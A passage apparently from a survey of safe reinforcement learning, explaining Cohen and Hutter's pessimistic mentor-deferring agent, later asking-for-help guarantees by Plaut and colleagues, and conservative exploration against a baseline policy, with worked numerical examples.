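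4. The worst-case value of crossing is therefore zero. If another action has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. Otherwise it defers to the mentor.

With κ = 0.96, the formula gives δ = 0.8, which is a very weak guarantee. The agent included C at that setting, but a little misleading evidence could have led it to exclude C.

The designer does not have to describe E or know that it is dangerous, as long as the list of models contains the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, and restricting E to events that a program can check within slightly tighter limits. The twin is then the program for the real world with a check for E added.

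Such a rich list leaves little initial probability for each entry. If the real world starts at 1% and its twin at a hundredth of that, a 99% guarantee requires κ = 0.999999. Watching the mentor first can help. If this raised the real world's probability to 50%, κ = 0.99995 would be enough.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the first occurrence of E, so if the mentor causes E once, the agent may cause it again. The guarantee also covers only actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that makes E likely later counts as a different event, which may be too hard to compute for the theorem to cover.

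### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They assume that the agent's lists include the real world and the mentor's real policy, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. Every reward is then evidence against the models that predict zero, so those models cannot keep the agent deferring.

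The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the mentor's policy is better by some fixed margin infinitely often. The agent would then keep deferring with at least some fixed probability, and would repeatedly observe the results of the mentor's actions over the next k steps. All the models it keeps would learn to predict those results. The worst-case value of copying the mentor for k steps would then come close to the true value, and the agent would already have taken any advantage available within those steps. The mentor's remaining advantage must therefore lie more than k steps ahead. This holds for every k, and because discounting multiplies rewards k steps ahead by γ^k, the remaining advantage falls below any fixed margin when k is large, which contradicts the assumption. Once the mentor has no advantage left, the agent has no reason to defer.

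The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time, whatever its κ. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains over human mentors, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They argue this informally and do not prove it.

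A stronger guarantee would conflict with safety. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain to become optimal in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep testing whether untried actions are better, and some of those actions are traps.

### Why an ensemble does not inherit the guarantee

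Nobody can run this agent except with a very simple list of models. The performance results also put no bound on how long deferral takes to die out. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in reply to a 2020 forum post in which Cohen, posting as michaelcohen, presented the design. Shah repeated Cohen's own warning that an agent cautious enough for people to trust might end up always deferring. The theorem rules this out only in the limit, and it may be that no real system would run long enough for deferral to die out. In *Safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen answers that more training data can show that some courses of action are harmless, which frees the agent to act.

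The minimum over an ensemble of networks can miss the worst case over world-models, because the ensemble may not contain the model that matters. If the robot drew ten models at random according to the probabilities in the table, it would miss model C about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To have a 95% chance of including a twin with a probability of 0.001, it would need about 3,000 draws. Trained networks are likely to do worse than random draws because they tend to share errors, and nothing in the training makes one of them predict disaster for an event that the data does not contain. The theorem therefore does not justify taking the minimum of two or ten critics.

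*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (Bernardi, Reber and colleagues, 2021) describes a practical approximation that the team built with Cohen's guidance. Their agent keeps a distribution over Q-values and acts on a quantile below the median, much as an agent with ten critics might use the second-lowest prediction. They tested it in a small grid with cliffs around the edge, where a fall meant zero reward forever. The agent stopped asking for help, outperformed its mentor and never fell. But the mentor was easy to beat because it moved safely but at random, and a test in a small grid gives little evidence of how the method would work with deep networks.

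### Later work on asking for help

Cohen developed the theory further in a thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, and later used it to criticise a safeguard used by several agents in earlier sections, which limits the KL divergence between a new policy and a trusted one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail in new situations if the agent has only a Bayesian imitation of the trusted policy. Suppose a person would never cross the bridge, but the imitation has too little data to rule it out and gives crossing a 1% chance. An agent that always crosses has a divergence of only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 from the imitation, although its divergence from the person is infinite. The paper proposes measuring the divergence from an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This imitator is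 also intractable, so the proposal could not be tested.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for guarantees within a finite time. They score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. This is demanding because a 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They show that without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks the mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, both the rate of asking and the agent's shortfall relative to the mentor approach zero.

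*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. The agent asks its mentor for help when its situation is unlike those it already knows, and assumes that what it learned in one state roughly holds in similar ones. The paper also uses a stricter comparison than Cohen and Hutter, who compare the agent with a mentor starting from wherever the agent has ended up. By their measure, a robot under a collapsed bridge matches its mentor, because neither could earn any reward there. Plaut and colleagues start both from the same initial state, so the reward lost because of the collapse counts against the agent.

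Their bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This growth is slower than T, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. But halving the bound on that average takes 64 times as many steps with two dimensions, and about 4 million times as many with ten. Many robots have more than ten joint angles and speeds, so the result is more useful as proof that safe learning is possible than as a plan for training a robot.

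### Exploring on a budget

Many systems already have a policy that works acceptably, such as a hand-tuned controller. Conservative exploration lets an agent experiment as long as its performance stays above a set fraction of what this baseline would have achieved. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea from bandit problems to reinforcement learning. For tasks with episodes, their condition is

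V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) k V(π_b) for every k,

where V is a policy's expected return per episode, π_j is the policy the agent ran in episode j, π_b is the baseline and α is the share of its return that the designer is willing to give up. The agent has to meet this condition with high probability throughout learning. The condition uses expected returns because even the best policy can have an unlucky run, so no algorithm could guarantee the same for actual rewards.

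Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode and α is 0.1, so the agent has to average at least 90. Each baseline episode then adds 10 to a budget for exploration. Before trying a policy that might earn nothing, the agent needs nine baseline episodes, since 900 over ten episodes averages 90. With a known lower bound of 60 on what the new policy earns, three are enough. With α = 0.05, the policy that might earn nothing would require 19 baseline episodes.

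Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of plausible models and optimistically picks the policy with the highest value in the most favourable one. It then checks the condition with pessimistic estimates, and runs the baseline if the check fails.

### Why the condition costs little in the long run

Regret is the total amount by which the agent's expected returns fall short of the best policy's. For a good optimistic algorithm, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the exploration budget grows linearly. Suppose that after k episodes, the agent's low estimate of its total return is at most 200√k below what the baseline would have earned. In the example above, the check is certain to succeed once 100k − 200√k ≥ 90k, which is true from episode 400 onwards, so the agent never has to run the baseline again after that. With α = 0.05, the agent reaches this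 point at episode 1,600.

Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove a bound of this kind for continuous states and actions. Their algorithm needs no model of the environment and estimates a new policy's return by reweighting episodes that earlier policies collected. In the most favourable case, regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K, the same order as without the condition. If episodes have a fixed length, it also grows roughly as √T in the number of steps T. The proof requires the policies to be similar enough for data from some to be informative about others.

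The theoretical margins were too wide for practical use, so in a continuous version of Mountain Car, Daoudi and colleagues capped them at a hand-picked value. With this cap, the agent never violated the condition and did almost as well as an unrestricted agent, which learned faster but violated the condition for a while. With other caps, the agent could need more than 5,000 iterations.

### Using an ensemble to check the budget

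For deep networks, Daoudi and colleagues replaced the theoretical margin with the disagreement within an ensemble. They evaluated each proposed policy by training five critics, each on a random part of the data. Their low estimate was the mean of the critics' estimates minus β times the standard deviation.

Suppose the five critics predict returns of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, which have a mean of 100 and a population standard deviation of 7.1. The estimate is the mean minus β standard deviations. With β = 1, it is 92.9, so an agent that must average 90 can run the policy immediately. With β = 5, it is 64.6, so the agent must first run three baseline episodes. Daoudi and colleagues used β = 5 for HalfCheetah but only 1 for Hopper, where the agent needed more exploration to learn.

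This version has no guarantee, because all five critics may overestimate the same policy. The low estimates were too high in the harder environments, so the researchers also had to tighten the condition. If the designer accepts a loss of 20%, the agent might check against a limit of 10%. With this correction, the agents met the condition most of the time, and data from the baseline seemed to help them learn faster. The researchers did only three runs per task, and the baselines came from partly trained agents that already collected useful data. The critics would learn much less from a baseline that always does the same thing.

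The ensemble here is used to check whether the agent may run a policy, and this check does not have to change the target the policy learns from. A designer could therefore train with averaged critics and still use a low estimate for the check.

### What each approach asks of people

A mentor has to be available at every step and act well in whatever situation the agent has reached. Unlike most methods that rely on supervision, Cohen and Hutter's does not require the mentor to notice when the agent is about to do something dangerous. The mentor only has to behave safely when asked, which is easier than recognising every sequence of actions that could end badly. But the mentor also makes the first attempt at anything new, so a mentor who doesn't know that a bridge is weak can send a robot across it.

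A baseline takes up far less of people's time than a mentor does. Somebody has to supply the policy once and either know roughly what return it gets or have the data to estimate it. After that, the agent can run the checks by itself. However, people who depend on the system while it learns may lose up to a share α of the expected return. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that sometimes takes a slow route.

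The budget is much less suitable for accidents. An agent that has built up a surplus over nine good episodes may use it all on one that earns no reward, and the condition does not distinguish a slow delivery from a wrecked robot. Conservative exploration also assumes that the agent can recover, either because the environment resets after each episode or, in Garcelon and colleagues' analysis of continuing tasks, because every policy can eventually get from any state to any other. Where a mistake can be permanent, the designer needs a mentor or a fallback that can take over mid-episode, like SOOPER's safe prior policy.

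A human mentor would be too slow for a robot like SOOPER's race car, because no person could answer a question between two of its decisions. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a program, so a fast robot could query a trusted controller instead. But the controller would then be the only source of new experience, and the robot might never learn about actions that the controller does not take.
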